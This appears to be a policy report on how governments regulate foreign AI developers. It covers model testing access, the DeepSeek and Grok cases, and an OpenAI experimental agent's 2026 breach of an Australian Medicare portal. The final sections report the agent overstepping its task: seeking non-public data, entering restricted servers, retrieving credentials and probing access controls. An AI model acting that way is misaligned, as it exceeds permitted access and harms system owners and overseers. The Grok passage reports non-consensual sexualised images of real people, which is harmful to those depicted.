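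No published account says that the White House cited a legal power for its request. The same office, with the Office of Science and Technology Policy, had informally asked for OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6 in June, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). In August The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*, citing CNBC, reported that Anthropic and OpenAI needed government approval for the partners that received their restricted models, though the White House called participation voluntary. After Washington's export order against Anthropic in June, a company had reason to treat a request as more than a suggestion. The American testing body could therefore test first despite its much smaller budget.

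On 12 October Narayan said the institute was evaluating "the latest generation of models, including Gemini 4 Argon". LBC, citing The Telegraph, reported that the White House had reversed its position after he lobbied it. Narayan's statement does not confirm this reversal, because the only model he named comes from Google, which was not one of the companies in Politico's report, and he did not say whether the institute had received Mythos 5.1. He said he was "very confident" that the institute would be able to test the latest models, but warned that a country "reliant on someone else's technology" could not assume that any arrangement was permanent.

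The December test gives better evidence about OpenAI. The institute tested GPT-6.2 Astra without its usual safeguards, which would have been very difficult without OpenAI's help. The institute also plans to test other companies' models on Zero Energy, but neither it nor Anthropic appears to have announced that the institute has received Mythos 5.1.

### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind has its headquarters and many of its researchers in London, but it is owned by Alphabet, Google's American parent company. The Indian Express describes Britain as "not home to any major AI developers", which is true only if a developer's home is where its owner is based.

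Some evidence suggests that the researchers' location helps Britain. Google DeepMind gave the institute early access to Gemini 3 and has signed a new research agreement with it. DeepMind's Argon was the only model Narayan could name in October. But OpenAI and Anthropic have also given the institute models before release, so a developer does not need to be in London to cooperate. The American official described a policy for all American companies, and Google may have received the same request without anyone reporting it.

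Ownership matters more if the US government gives an order. The government has authority over Alphabet and its American servers wherever the researchers work. If it barred foreign nationals from using a new Gemini model, as it did with Anthropic's models in June, Google could not lawfully give the model to the British institute. The order would also stop many of DeepMind's London staff from using a model they had helped build. Google would have a stronger reason to resist the order than a company with almost all its staff in the United States, and the government might hesitate to issue it.

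Britain could also use DeepMind's presence in London. Parliament could require the company by law to hand over records, answer questions and admit testers, and British courts could enforce that law against the company and its managers in Britain. The courts would find it harder to seize a copy of a model that Google kept on servers abroad, but the people who know how the model works would be within their jurisdiction. Britain has no such law, so it is unclear whether Alphabet would comply, claim that American law prevented it, or move the work elsewhere.

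### The case for legal powers

Labour's 2024 manifesto promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models", according to Ritchie's *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*. In power, Labour has mostly preferred to leave AI to existing regulators. Minister Feryal Clark, asked in July 2025 about giving the AI Security Institute statutory powers, said that most AI systems should be regulated "at the point of use", according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025). For instance, a medical regulator would supervise AI in hospitals, and a financial regulator would supervise it in banks. Narayan repeated the argument in April 2026 and said that the institute's role was to build an evidence base for government decisions, according to Parallel Parliament.

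Regulating AI at the point of use makes sense for a hospital's diagnostic tool, because the medical regulator knows what a dangerous mistake looks like. It works badly for Mythos 5.1, which had no British users when Anthropic released it, so a British regulator had no use to supervise. Clark and Narayan allowed for exceptions, since their claim was about most AI systems.

Pressure for a law grew during 2026. Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for an AI law and an independent regulator. Its chair, the Labour MP Alex Sobel, said that if the government waited to see what happened, it would notice growing risks too late, according to TRT Haber's *İngiliz Parlamentosu’ndan yapay zeka yasası çağrısı*. Acting as an individual member, Sobel also proposed a bill to ban the development of superintelligent AI in Britain. Such bills rarely become law without government support.

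The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee made the most detailed proposal in *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November. The committee praised the institute but identified ten gaps in British safeguards. It warned that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee early access to models, reports of incidents, or action when the government and a company disagree about safety. The last problem would remain even if every developer shared every model. If the institute had judged Astra too dangerous to release, ministers could have asked OpenAI to wait, but the institute could not have blocked the release.

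The committee wants a bill in the next parliamentary session and a regulator separate from the institute. According to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*, this regulator could require independent checks of safety claims, pause high-risk training, prohibit a release and suspend a service. Developers told the committee that they would not release unsafe models, but they use different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether they meet them. Keeping the regulator separate might preserve some of the institute's informal relations with companies, though developers would still be more guarded if they expected the institute to pass its findings to the regulator.

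Prime Minister Andy Burnham has put more emphasis on an international agreement. On 30 November he told MPs that he wanted the G20 countries to sign a compact on AI at their Manchester summit in November 2027. He was responding in part to a warning from the institute's two directors, who wrote in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026) that current safety techniques "have significant limitations" (The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*). Burnham wants developers to report incidents and independent experts to assess them. For now, he has asked companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help (IBTimes UK, *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*).

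An agreement that included the United States would solve much of Britain's jurisdiction problem, because the US government could enforce it against American developers. But President Trump has dismissed worldwide AI regulation as a "globalist scheme", and Burnham himself accepts that the world cannot wait until the 2027 summit to act. Meanwhile, the government is funding work to detect and investigate harm. The October budget included £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit, which will investigate incidents involving rogue AI agents, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments*. The unit will still depend on foreign developers for their logs.

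### What a British law could do abroad

The committee acknowledges that most of the leading developers are beyond Britain's jurisdiction. Its proposed regulator could order Google DeepMind to pause a training run in London, but it could not enforce such an order against a run in Texas unless the developer had something to lose in Britain.

OpenAI and Anthropic have customers and staff in Britain, so they have something to lose. Parliament could make testing a condition of selling a model to British users and let the regulator block the sale if a company refused. In the invented example for the EU, separate rules became worth obeying when the market made up 1% of turnover. Britain accounts for roughly 3% of the world economy. If its share of AI sales is similar, it is well above that threshold, and a developer would probably accept British testing to stay in the market.

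A threat to block sales is weaker when the developer does not sell the model that the regulator wants to test. Britain could make the sale of Anthropic's public models conditional on access to Mythos 5.1, but if Anthropic refused, British customers would lose the public models. A Chinese developer with no British staff or sales could ignore an order. If it published its model's weights, the regulator could act only against the people and companies that used or hosted copies in Britain.

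American law could also forbid what British law required. A company facing incompatible orders would probably obey the government with more power over its managers and assets, which for Anthropic is the US government. But the reported September request apparently had no legal force. If British law had required testing, Anthropic could have told the White House that it had a legal duty to share its models, and refusing to do so would have had consequences for it in Britain. Washington could then have blocked the testing with another export order, but that would have required using a formal legal power to stop an ally from testing a model.

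## How states blocked DeepSeek and Grok

Nearly every government can try to block a foreign AI service on its territory. Italy and South Korea restricted the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek in early 2025. In January 2026, Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's American company xAI. All four governments acted quickly, but these measures did not always change what the companies did.

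### Why local firms are easier to regulate

Hacker and colleagues expect deployer states to do fairly well as long as they regulate how people use AI, because more companies can adapt a frontier model than build one. Building one takes enormous resources, so only a few developers do it. Adapting a finished model for a bank or a hospital is similar to ordinary software development, so many small firms can do it.

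A government can punish local firms without help from abroad. None of them is powerful enough to demand lenient enforcement, and those that have paid to comply want the government to catch competitors that haven't. The regulator also competes with fewer rich employers for technical staff, and some of the enforcement can come from private lawsuits. Hacker and colleagues say all this holds only where many firms compete to supply AI applications, so they advise governments to prevent market concentration first.

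This argument applies poorly to DeepSeek's app and Grok because their developers serve the public without a local firm in between. A regulator has to deal with the foreign company directly or act through a local company that the service depends on, such as an app store or an internet provider.

### Italy's order to a company that denied being there

Millions of people downloaded DeepSeek's app within days of its success in January 2025. DeepSeek had no office in the EU, but the GDPR still applied because the company offered its service to people there. As evidence, the Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection (2025) noted that DeepSeek described its app in German in the German app stores and let people use it in German.

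Because DeepSeek had no European office, more regulators could act against it. A company established in the EU deals mainly with the data protection authority of one member state, and for many technology companies that state is Ireland. The consumer group Euroconsumers (2025) argued in its complaint to the Italian authority that this rule did not cover DeepSeek and that Italy could therefore act alone.

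On 28 January 2025, Italy's data protection authority asked the two Chinese companies behind DeepSeek what personal data they collected, from where and why, according to datenschutz notizen. It also asked for their legal basis and whether they stored the data in China. Two days later, the companies replied that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. The authority's press release, *Intelligenza artificiale* (Garante privacy, 2025), calls this reply "entirely unsatisfactory". The authority ordered the companies the same day to stop processing Italian users' data, and opened an investigation. D'Ottavio's *The Garante imposes a definitive limitation on the processing* describes the order as definitive, so it has no end date.

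Italy's authority issued its order very quickly, two days after its inquiry, but could not check whether the companies complied. They denied its jurisdiction, and the activity it told them to stop took place on servers in China. The visible change was the DeepSeek app's removal from Italian app stores, which happened on 29 January, before the order, and did not delete the app from anyone's phone.

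DeepSeek later became more cooperative, settling a case with Italy's competition authority about a year after denying that it operated in the country. The authority had investigated whether DeepSeek failed to warn users that its answers could be false, and closed the case when the company accepted binding commitments, according to Newsmax's *Governments Turn the Heat Up on DeepSeek* (2026). A clearer warning is easy to add, though, and the settlement did not concern where DeepSeek keeps its data.

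### South Korea's ten-week pause

South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission obtained more from DeepSeek than Italy did, although it began by recommending, not ordering, that DeepSeek suspend its service while bringing the app into line with Korean law. DeepSeek agreed and, as Fortune (2025) reported, acknowledged that it had not given enough thought to Korean privacy rules.

The suspension blocked only new downloads, starting at 6 pm on 15 February 2025. People who already had the app could keep using it, and anyone could use the website, according to Asia Business Daily's *Temporarily Suspended from 6 p.m. on the 15th*. The commission could only urge users not to enter personal information.

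The commission used the pause to inspect how DeepSeek handled data. On 24 April it announced that DeepSeek had sent Korean users' personal information to companies in China and the United States without the users' consent. DeepSeek had also sent the text of their prompts to Volcano Engine, a subsidiary of TikTok's Chinese owner, ByteDance. DeepSeek said it had done this to improve the user experience and had blocked the transfer of prompts from 10 April, according to a Reuters report republished by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre.

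The commission recommended that DeepSeek delete the prompts it had sent to Volcano, appoint a representative in South Korea and improve its security. According to Radio Free Asia's *China's DeepSeek transferred South Korean user info overseas* (2025), if DeepSeek accepted the recommendations within ten days, they would have the same standing as an official correction order, and the company would have to report within 60 days on what it had done.

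DeepSeek restored downloads on 28 April, about ten weeks after suspending them. Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Resumes App Downloads in Korea After Two Months* reports that by then the company had a Korean-language privacy policy, which disclosed transfers to three companies in China and one in the United States and said users could refuse them. Users could also keep their prompts out of AI training. Korea JoongAng Daily's *DeepSeek ordered to revise personal data policies, delete mishandled user information* (2025) reports that DeepSeek had introduced this option on 17 March, after the commission raised the issue.

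When downloads resumed, the commission had not verified that the prompts sent to Volcano had been deleted. An official said it could confirm this only after receiving the relevant materials. Digital Policy Alert's *Personal Information Protection Commission issued investigation finding on DeepSeek* (2025) lists the case as concluded on 27 November 2025. The commission issued that finding during the final round of a competition for good public administration, where it had an incentive to present its work as a success.

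DeepSeek cooperated in South Korea and resisted in Europe, probably because South Korea's demands were easier to meet. DeepSeek could publish a policy, add an option and stop sending prompts to one company without changing how its service worked. The Korean commission also let it keep storing data in China. Market size can't explain the difference, because the EU is a much larger market.

### Berlin's attempt through the app stores

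On 6 May 2025, Meike Kamp, Berlin's data protection commissioner, asked DeepSeek to withdraw its apps from German app stores, stop sending personal data to China, or meet the EU's conditions for sending it there.

The EU allows a company to send personal data to another country if the European Commission has found that the country protects data adequately. Otherwise, the company must provide safeguards that give equivalent protection. The Commission has made no such finding for China, so DeepSeek had to show that Germans' data was as safe there as in Europe. Kamp pointed out that Chinese authorities have extensive rights to data held by Chinese companies. DeepSeek could not change that by rewriting its privacy policy, and it did not convince her that the data had equivalent protection.

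DeepSeek did not comply, so Kamp turned to Apple and Google, which run the main app stores and have subsidiaries in Ireland. On 27 June she reported the app to both companies as illegal content under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms. They had to review her report promptly and decide what to do, but did not have to remove the app.

Both companies refused, according to the Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection's annual report, *Jahresbericht der Berliner Beauftragten für Datenschutz und Informationsfreiheit zum 31. Dezember 2025*. The authority planned to complain to them under the DSA's appeal procedure and might begin dispute settlement if that failed. Nearly eight months after her first request, Kamp had not succeeded in getting the data moved or the app removed.

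The law professor Theodore Christakis thinks she used the wrong law in the wrong way. Cross-Border Data Forum's *From Transfers to Takedowns* summarises his argument that a non-binding notice leaves Apple and Google to decide a difficult privacy case. He would reserve the app-store route for uncooperative companies with no base in the EU, and pursue it through a binding order that the recipient can challenge in court.

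He also argues that Kamp misidentified the offence. Under European guidelines, a foreign company that collects data directly from a user has not made a "transfer", so the rules on transfers do not apply to that step. This objection is serious but may not defeat the case, because Kamp's office says DeepSeek passes the data to other companies in China that process it on DeepSeek's behalf, and that second step could count as a transfer.

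The Irish authority can act more directly when a Chinese-owned service has a company in Dublin, because the service cannot then claim that it has no business in Europe. In May 2025 the authority fined TikTok €530 million over access from China to European users' data, though TikTok can contest a fine in court. The authority has since opened an inquiry into SHEIN Ireland, part of the online fashion retailer, over data transfers to China, according to Mondaq's *Two-Minute Recap* (2026).

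### Why it matters where the data is

DeepSeek was subject to European law even though it kept its servers in China, but their location made it harder for regulators to check what it told them. The Korean commission had to rely on what DeepSeek sent. If the prompts had been on a server in Seoul, the commission could have sent inspectors to examine the logs, question technicians and look for remaining copies.

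DeepSeek's location also makes it harder for users to get redress. A German user can ask a German court to order the company to delete a conversation or pay damages, but the judgment would be hard to enforce if DeepSeek ignored it and kept all its assets in China. Kamp says that if Chinese authorities obtain the conversation, the user has no enforceable rights or effective legal remedy in China of the kind that EU law guarantees.

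Moving the servers to Europe would make them easier to inspect but might not keep the data from China, because staff in China could still log in remotely. The Irish case against TikTok was largely about this kind of access. To satisfy Kamp, DeepSeek might have needed a separate European operation whose systems its staff in China could not access.

Tom's Guide's *DeepSeek just got banned from federal agencies* reports that DeepSeek's February 2026 privacy policy still says the company collects, processes and stores personal data in China.

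Some governments protected their own data by barring officials or public bodies from using DeepSeek's services. Newsmax lists Australia, Taiwan, the Czech Republic and the Netherlands among them. A government can enforce such a ban as an employer, without DeepSeek's cooperation, but the ban doesn't protect the rest of the population.

### From a download to a local server

The Italian order came too late to keep DeepSeek's model out of Italy. Ten days earlier, on 20 January 2025, the company had published the weights of its R1 model under a licence that lets anyone copy, modify and sell them. Microsoft and Amazon began offering R1 to their cloud customers in the same week as the order.

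Suppose a software company in Munich wants to sell hospitals a tool that summarises doctors' notes. It downloads DeepSeek's R1 model from Hugging Face. R1 has 671 billion parameters, which take up 671 gigabytes at one byte each. A server with eight Nvidia H100 chips has only 640 gigabytes of chip memory, so the company rents one with eight H200s, which has 1,128 gigabytes, in a Frankfurt data centre. It writes instructions for the model and connects it to the hospitals' software. The hospitals send notes to the Frankfurt server, which returns summaries. DeepSeek never receives the notes and may never know that the tool exists.

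| Step | Who carries it out | What a German authority can do |
|---|---|---|
| Training | DeepSeek, in China | Ask for information, with little power to compel an answer |
| Publication | DeepSeek, through Hugging Face | Ask the platform to remove the files; existing copies remain |
| Running the model | The Munich company, in Frankfurt | Inspect the server, order changes, stop the service or fine the company |
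| Use | The hospitals | Require checks, forbid particular uses or order them to delete patient data |
| Private copying | Anyone with suitable hardware | Very little, unless a harmful use leads investigators to that person |

An app depends on a connection to its developer's servers, so an order to cut that connection can stop it. Such an order would not stop the Munich company's copy of the model, which runs on a server in Frankfurt and needs no connection to DeepSeek. DeepSeek could not switch off that server even if it wanted to recall the model.

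Hacker and colleagues' argument works well for the third and fourth rows. The Munich company has managers, assets and competitors in Germany, and the hospitals answer to German authorities. The copy in Frankfurt also removes Kamp's concern, because no patient data goes to China. The head of the Korean privacy commission recognised this difference while the app was suspended, saying that companies' use of open-source models was "something to be encouraged", provided that agencies watched for security problems, according to Asia Business Daily's *Goh Hak-su, Head of the KBO Committee, "DeepSeek intends to comply"*.

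Running a model on a local server doesn't solve problems that arose during training. The Berlin authority warns in its annual report that personal data a language model has absorbed may be impossible to erase without deleting the model and, after publication, every copy. The alternative to deletion is retraining the model to "unlearn" the data. A Berliner whose address R1 had memorised could make the Munich company filter it out of its answers, but thousands of other copies would still contain the address.

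The United States, where several of DeepSeek's main rivals are based, has the same difficulty when its own agencies use Chinese model weights. On 24 July 2026 the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) ordered civilian federal agencies to remove DeepSeek's products and stop buying them, according to ExecutiveGov's *DHS Orders Federal Agencies to Remove DeepSeek Products* (2026). The order, which became public in October, also covers tools that other companies have built with DeepSeek's models, but it does not apply to private users.

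The DHS order applies to federal agencies, and through them to vendors that want government contracts, but not to DeepSeek itself. The agencies must first find the tools that use DeepSeek, which Udinmwen (2026), in *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems*, calls a major challenge. A vendor's product may not show which model it runs.

The reasons for removing such tools are also weaker than those for removing the app. DHS worried mainly that officials' prompts would reach China, which need not happen if an American vendor runs the model on American servers. It also warned that the models themselves might contain malware or other vulnerabilities. But according to IBTimes UK's *US Orders DeepSeek Off Government Systems* (2026), the research it cited found vulnerabilities in DeepSeek's iPhone app, which do not show that the model's weights are unsafe.

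### China's controls before a launch

Regulators outside China questioned DeepSeek after the public had begun using it, while Chinese regulators, chiefly the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), can act before a launch. Under rules in force since August 2023, a company that offers the Chinese public a generative AI service capable of influencing public opinion, which in practice includes general chatbots, must carry out a security assessment and register with the authorities.

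A 2024 technical standard describes the assessment. Assessors check at least 4,000 samples of training data by hand, and at least 96% must be acceptable. They put at least 1,000 test questions to the model, and at least 90% of its answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of the questions it is supposed to refuse, but no more than 5% of those it should answer. Many of the forbidden subjects are political, so a high score does not show that a model is safe in other respects.

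Registration can delay a launch. Baidu presented its chatbot Ernie Bot in March 2023 but opened it to the general public only on 31 August, after receiving approval. Chinese authorities had registered 302 generative AI services by the end of 2024. The rules also require companies under inspection to explain the sources, size and types of their training data. A foreign data protection authority can ask DeepSeek for the same information, but the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) has jurisdiction over the managers who decide whether to provide it.

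The developers' location is only part of the explanation. Italy could pass a law requiring approval before any chatbot launches, but a foreign company could put its service online without it, and Italy would then have to block the service. China already has an extensive system for blocking foreign websites, and its AI rules provide for technical measures against foreign services that break them.

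Chinese registration also does little to protect people abroad. The rules protect the public in mainland China and exclude research and internal use not open to the public. They don't require DeepSeek to protect German users' conversations to German standards. It is less clear how they apply to a company that publishes weights without offering a service.

### Grok's sexualised images

In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok to edit photographs of real women, and in some cases children, to show them in bikinis or even less clothing. Grok posted many of the results publicly. xAI owned both X and Grok, so the same company made and distributed the images.

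The table lists official actions in January and early February 2026 alongside the company's changes. It draws on statements by the governments, the regulators and the company.

| Date | Official action | Company's change |
|---|---|---|
| 2 January | India's IT ministry gives X 72 hours to report on its measures | |
| 3 January | Malaysia's communications regulator sends X and xAI a first notice | |
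| 5 January | Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, gives X until 9 January to explain itself | |
| 8 January | The European Commission orders X to keep its documents on Grok; Malaysia sends a second notice | |
| 9 January | Ofcom's deadline | X limits image requests to Grok's account to paying users |
| 10–11 January | Indonesia, then Malaysia, blocks Grok | |
| 12 January | Ofcom opens a formal investigation | |
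| 14 January | California's attorney general announces an investigation | Hours later, X announces that Grok's account will not edit real people into revealing clothing for any user |
| 16 January | California's attorney general demands that xAI stop producing the images | |
| 23 January | Malaysia lifts its block | X has given assurances on safety measures |
| 26 January | The Commission opens a formal investigation | |
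| 1 February | Indonesia lifts its block on conditions | X has made written commitments |

X made its first change before any of these blocks, while India, Malaysia, Britain and the EU were asking questions. The change let only paying users make the images through Grok's account. The British government called it insulting to victims.

X made the larger change on 14 January, after the blocks in Indonesia and Malaysia, Ofcom's investigation and the announcement by California's attorney general. The California announcement came last, a few hours before the change, and the state had power over an American company that no foreign government had. But the order of events does not show that the attorney general caused the change. X probably needed more than a few hours to design and install new restrictions, so it may have begun work before he spoke.

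The wording of X's announcement is better evidence of what the company was responding to. Besides the worldwide restriction on editing, X said it would stop users from generating images of real people in bikinis or underwear in places where this was illegal, which shows that it was paying attention to differences between national laws. Two days earlier, Britain had announced that it would bring into force an offence of creating intimate images without consent. X also had a commercial reason to act worldwide, because three American senators had asked Apple and Google on 9 January to remove X and Grok from their app stores.

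Malaysia's case suggests that a block can get a government a better response from a company. Its regulator said on 11 January that X had answered its two notices mainly by pointing to tools for users to report harmful content. The regulator lifted the block twelve days later, after X assured it that safety measures were in place. But X had already announced its worldwide change by then, so Malaysia may have obtained little that other countries did not.

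X's announcement applied to Grok's account on the social network. Reporters could still get sexualised images of real people from the separate Grok app and website. Ofcom was investigating X, but said it could not pursue the separate service over the creation of these images because of how Britain's Online Safety Act covers chatbots. Parliament could close that gap even though xAI is not based in Britain.

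The European Commission is investigating whether X assessed and reduced the risks of Grok's functions before introducing them on the platform, according to Buza and Deeg (2026), in *Global Digital Policy Roundup*. The Commission also widened an older investigation to cover X's switch to a Grok-based system for recommending posts. European law therefore required X to consider the dangers before launch, much as Chinese law requires a security assessment. But X did not need the Commission's approval, so the Commission examined its precautions only after people had been harmed. Buza and Deeg also record enforcement cases against X that month in Indonesia, India, South Korea, Australia and Canada.

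### Harms that a block can stop

A block works best when the people harmed are the service's own local users. If a Korean never installs DeepSeek, the app can't send that person's prompts to China. Suspending downloads protected people who had not yet joined, but not existing users who continued to enter prompts. Blocking the website as well would have stopped most of them, although some would have used a virtual private network (VPN), which makes a user appear to be in another country. Neither measure could retrieve data that had already left Korea.

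Grok's images harmed people who might never have used it. When Indonesia blocked Grok, users in other countries could still upload a photograph of an Indonesian woman and ask for a sexualised version. X stayed online in Indonesia, so her neighbours could see the picture. The worldwide restriction on editing probably protected Indonesian women more than Indonesia's block did, because it also applied to users abroad.

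Indonesia could have put more pressure on the company by blocking X as well. Brazil's Supreme Court blocked X in August 2024, after it defied orders to remove accounts and closed its Brazilian office. X eventually removed the accounts, appointed a legal representative and paid its fines, and the court restored the service on 8 October. By then, Brazilian users had been without the whole network for more than five weeks.

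## Australia and the OpenAI agent in a Medicare portal

In June 2026 an experimental OpenAI agent, an AI system that carries out tasks by browsing websites and running programs, broke into an Australian government website. Indonesia and Malaysia could block Grok because xAI offered it to people there, but no Australian was using this agent, and OpenAI did not intend to release it. The Australian government learned of the breach 83 days later, when OpenAI sent an email.

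### From the breach to the hearing

OpenAI had asked the agent a harmless question about how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in the state of Victoria. The agent was supposed to answer from published statistics, according to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), which quotes OpenAI's statement of 28 September. When it had trouble finding the figure, it tried and failed to get non-public data from one government statistics agency, then turned to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a public website with figures on Australia's public health insurance scheme.

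Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, runs that site. The agent got into the non-public part, where it ran commands, read internal files and source code, and wrote files to the server. According to the transcript of Prime Minister Anthony Albanese's first public statement on the breach (*Press conference*, 2026), the site holds non-sensitive statistics and there was no evidence of a broader compromise of the agency's network.

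Most of the dates in the table come from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament. These dates are in Australian Eastern Standard Time. OpenAI's date of 18 June refers to the same event as 19 June in the table, because it was still the previous day in California.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
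|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia's staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the vulnerability | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the breach | 92 |
| 24 September | Albanese tells the public | 97 |
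| 6 October | OpenAI answers questions at a parliamentary hearing | 109 |

For the first 54 days, OpenAI did not know about the breach either. It looked through its earlier training and evaluation runs only after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July.

OpenAI then knew about the breach for at least 29 days without telling Australia. In early September, during that period, Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in California to discuss working together, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese’s AI safeguards push* (2026). Altman may not have known about the breach, but his security team had recorded it about three weeks earlier.

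The Australian government took another nine days to inform the prime minister's office. OpenAI had written to an address for cybersecurity tips from the public, which staff checked once a day, and a weekend passed before they began to test the claim. Albanese announced the breach five days after his office learned of it, on the same day he called for AI safeguards at the United Nations. By then, officials worried that OpenAI would announce it first.

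### A model with no customers

OpenAI says the breach happened during "internal training and evaluation", but does not say which of the two the agent was in. The difference hardly matters for Australia, because neither is commercial use. The model was for internal use only and lacked some of the safeguards in OpenAI's public products. An Australian law requiring every AI model to pass a safety test before sale would not have applied to it.

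Blocking ChatGPT in Australia would not have kept the agent out either, because the agent reached the portal over the open internet, as any visitor could. Blocking OpenAI's own internet addresses might also have failed, since OpenAI's agents used third-party browsing and download services at another Australian agency.

Australia could still impose conditions on the company instead of the model. The Straits Times reports that Rebecca Johnson, an AI evaluation specialist at the University of Sydney, wants companies that operate in Australia to follow its rules and report regularly on their evaluations. OpenAI already has duties under the country's Online Safety Act, but its explanation of them, *The Australian Online Safety Act*, concerns illegal and harmful content on services that people use.

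A broader law could make the sale of ChatGPT in Australia depend on how OpenAI runs its experiments in California. The European Commission's questions to OpenAI about escaped agents rest on a similar idea. Such a law would work only with companies that want Australian customers, and a developer with none could do the same damage.

### Four powers and the evidence in the United States

The server was under Australian control, so investigators could examine it with help from the Australian Signals Directorate, the government's electronic intelligence and cybersecurity agency. This examination could show what the agent did to the portal. Investigators would need the agent's logs and OpenAI's messages to learn why the agent did it, what safeguards the company had switched off and what its staff knew in August. Those records belong to OpenAI, and most are presumably in the United States.

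The Privacy Act 1988 covers foreign companies that carry on business in Australia, and the Information Commissioner can demand documents from them and seek penalties if they refuse. But the act protects personal information, and neither the government nor OpenAI reported that the agent had accessed any. The duty to notify people of a data breach falls on the organisation that held the data, which here was the victim, Services Australia. A foreign company can also contest the commissioner's jurisdiction. When the commissioner sued Facebook in March 2020 over the Cambridge Analytica scandal, they argued for three years about whether the American parent company carried on business in Australia.

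Australia's Criminal Code applies to someone who hacks an Australian computer from abroad. To prove the basic offence, unauthorised access to restricted data, prosecutors must show that the offender intended the access and knew it was unauthorised. An AI agent is not a person they can charge, so they would have to show that OpenAI or one of its employees had the necessary intent. A company can be guilty if it permitted an offence, even through a corporate culture that tolerated it, but OpenAI says it did not intend the agent to enter the portal.

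Australian police could ask the US Justice Department to obtain OpenAI's records under a mutual legal assistance treaty. An American court could then compel the company to produce them, but such requests need the US government's cooperation and often take months. An agreement in force since 2024 also lets Australian agencies send orders directly to American communications and cloud companies, but it would probably not help here. It covers crimes with a maximum sentence of at least three years, and the basic hacking offence has a maximum of two. It is also meant for data that companies hold for their users, not for a company's own data such as OpenAI's training logs.

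In October the government was still considering whether the breach had violated Australian law, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. The Indonesian report *Albanese Ungkap Agen AI OpenAI Akses Portal Medicare Australia Tanpa Izin* (2026) says the government's legal review includes the question of who is responsible when an agent goes beyond what its developer intended.

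A parliamentary committee can summon witnesses and documents, and parliament can fine or imprison people who refuse, but it has no practical way to do so if they stay in California. Altman declined to appear before the joint committee on AI, and OpenAI sent its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). Once Kwon was in Sydney, parliament could have punished him for misleading the committee, but it could not have searched his company's files. The emails that parliament obtained in November came from the minister responsible for Services Australia, after a senator asked for them.

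When a government buys an AI service, its contract can require the supplier to keep logs, report incidents and admit auditors. The government can enforce those terms against a foreign supplier, including in an American court if the contract allows. But Australia would have needed such a contract before June, and the contract would have had to cover OpenAI's internal experiments as well as the service Australia was buying.

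Australia can also offer OpenAI a place to build. In *$7 billion infrastructure deal to boost AI in Australia*, Charlton, Chalmers and Ayres welcomed an agreement that OpenAI had signed. The company is also involved in building a huge data centre outside Sydney. These plans gave OpenAI a reason to apologise in person and probably did more to bring Kwon to Sydney than the committee's legal powers did. But ministers want the investment, which gives them a reason to go easy on the company.

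Of the four powers, only criminal law gave Australia a clear way to compel production of records in the United States, and that required American help. Australia could use the other three to put pressure on OpenAI through its Australian business.

### What OpenAI conceded and disputed

In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised for both the unauthorised access and its own response. At the hearing, Kwon said the company "should have informed the impacted parties much sooner". According to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*, he explained that staff had treated the breach as a technical matter and contacted their technical counterparts. He agreed that OpenAI should have gone directly to ministers.

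Kwon said the company had waited because it wanted to learn more facts. But after at least 29 days it still got an important fact wrong. In its email of 10 September, the company said it had found no evidence that the agent had accessed credentials, such as passwords or access keys, but in its statement of 28 September it said the agent had retrieved some. An earlier warning would have been less complete, but Services Australia could have begun to secure its server in August.

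OpenAI disputed how serious some of the other incidents were. It said that its agents had found an exposed access key to a Victorian health reporting system, but that it was unclear how much of the information there should have been accessible. It also said that attempts to get around access controls at the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare had failed. Marles had earlier said that the agent's activity on these sites was within what an ordinary user may do, so the conduct OpenAI later described was in some ways more serious than what the government had reported.

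Kwon called the Medicare breach accidental and "not super-sophisticated", and suggested that Australian organisations invest more in protecting their websites. The suggestion suited OpenAI, but it was reasonable, since the government had not noticed the breach in June. Kwon agreed that it might have gone undiscovered without his company's email. Albanese had already said that the investigation would examine why government systems missed it, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

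OpenAI promised to give the affected agencies technical support and to set up an Australian task force with independent experts, according to Anews' *OpenAI apologizes to Australia over unauthorized AI access to government websites* (2026). The company also cut off live internet access in the research environments involved, where models now work from stored copies of web pages. The government formed its own task force and ordered a rapid review by its agencies. Information Age reported on 1 December that the breach had strengthened the case for a dedicated AI safety law, which the government could introduce in 2027.

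### Whether hosting OpenAI would have helped

OpenAI is based in the United States, but AI agents got into US government websites too. FBC News' *Government’s AI hack reveal all in the timing* lists the websites of the Commerce Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, among those they entered.

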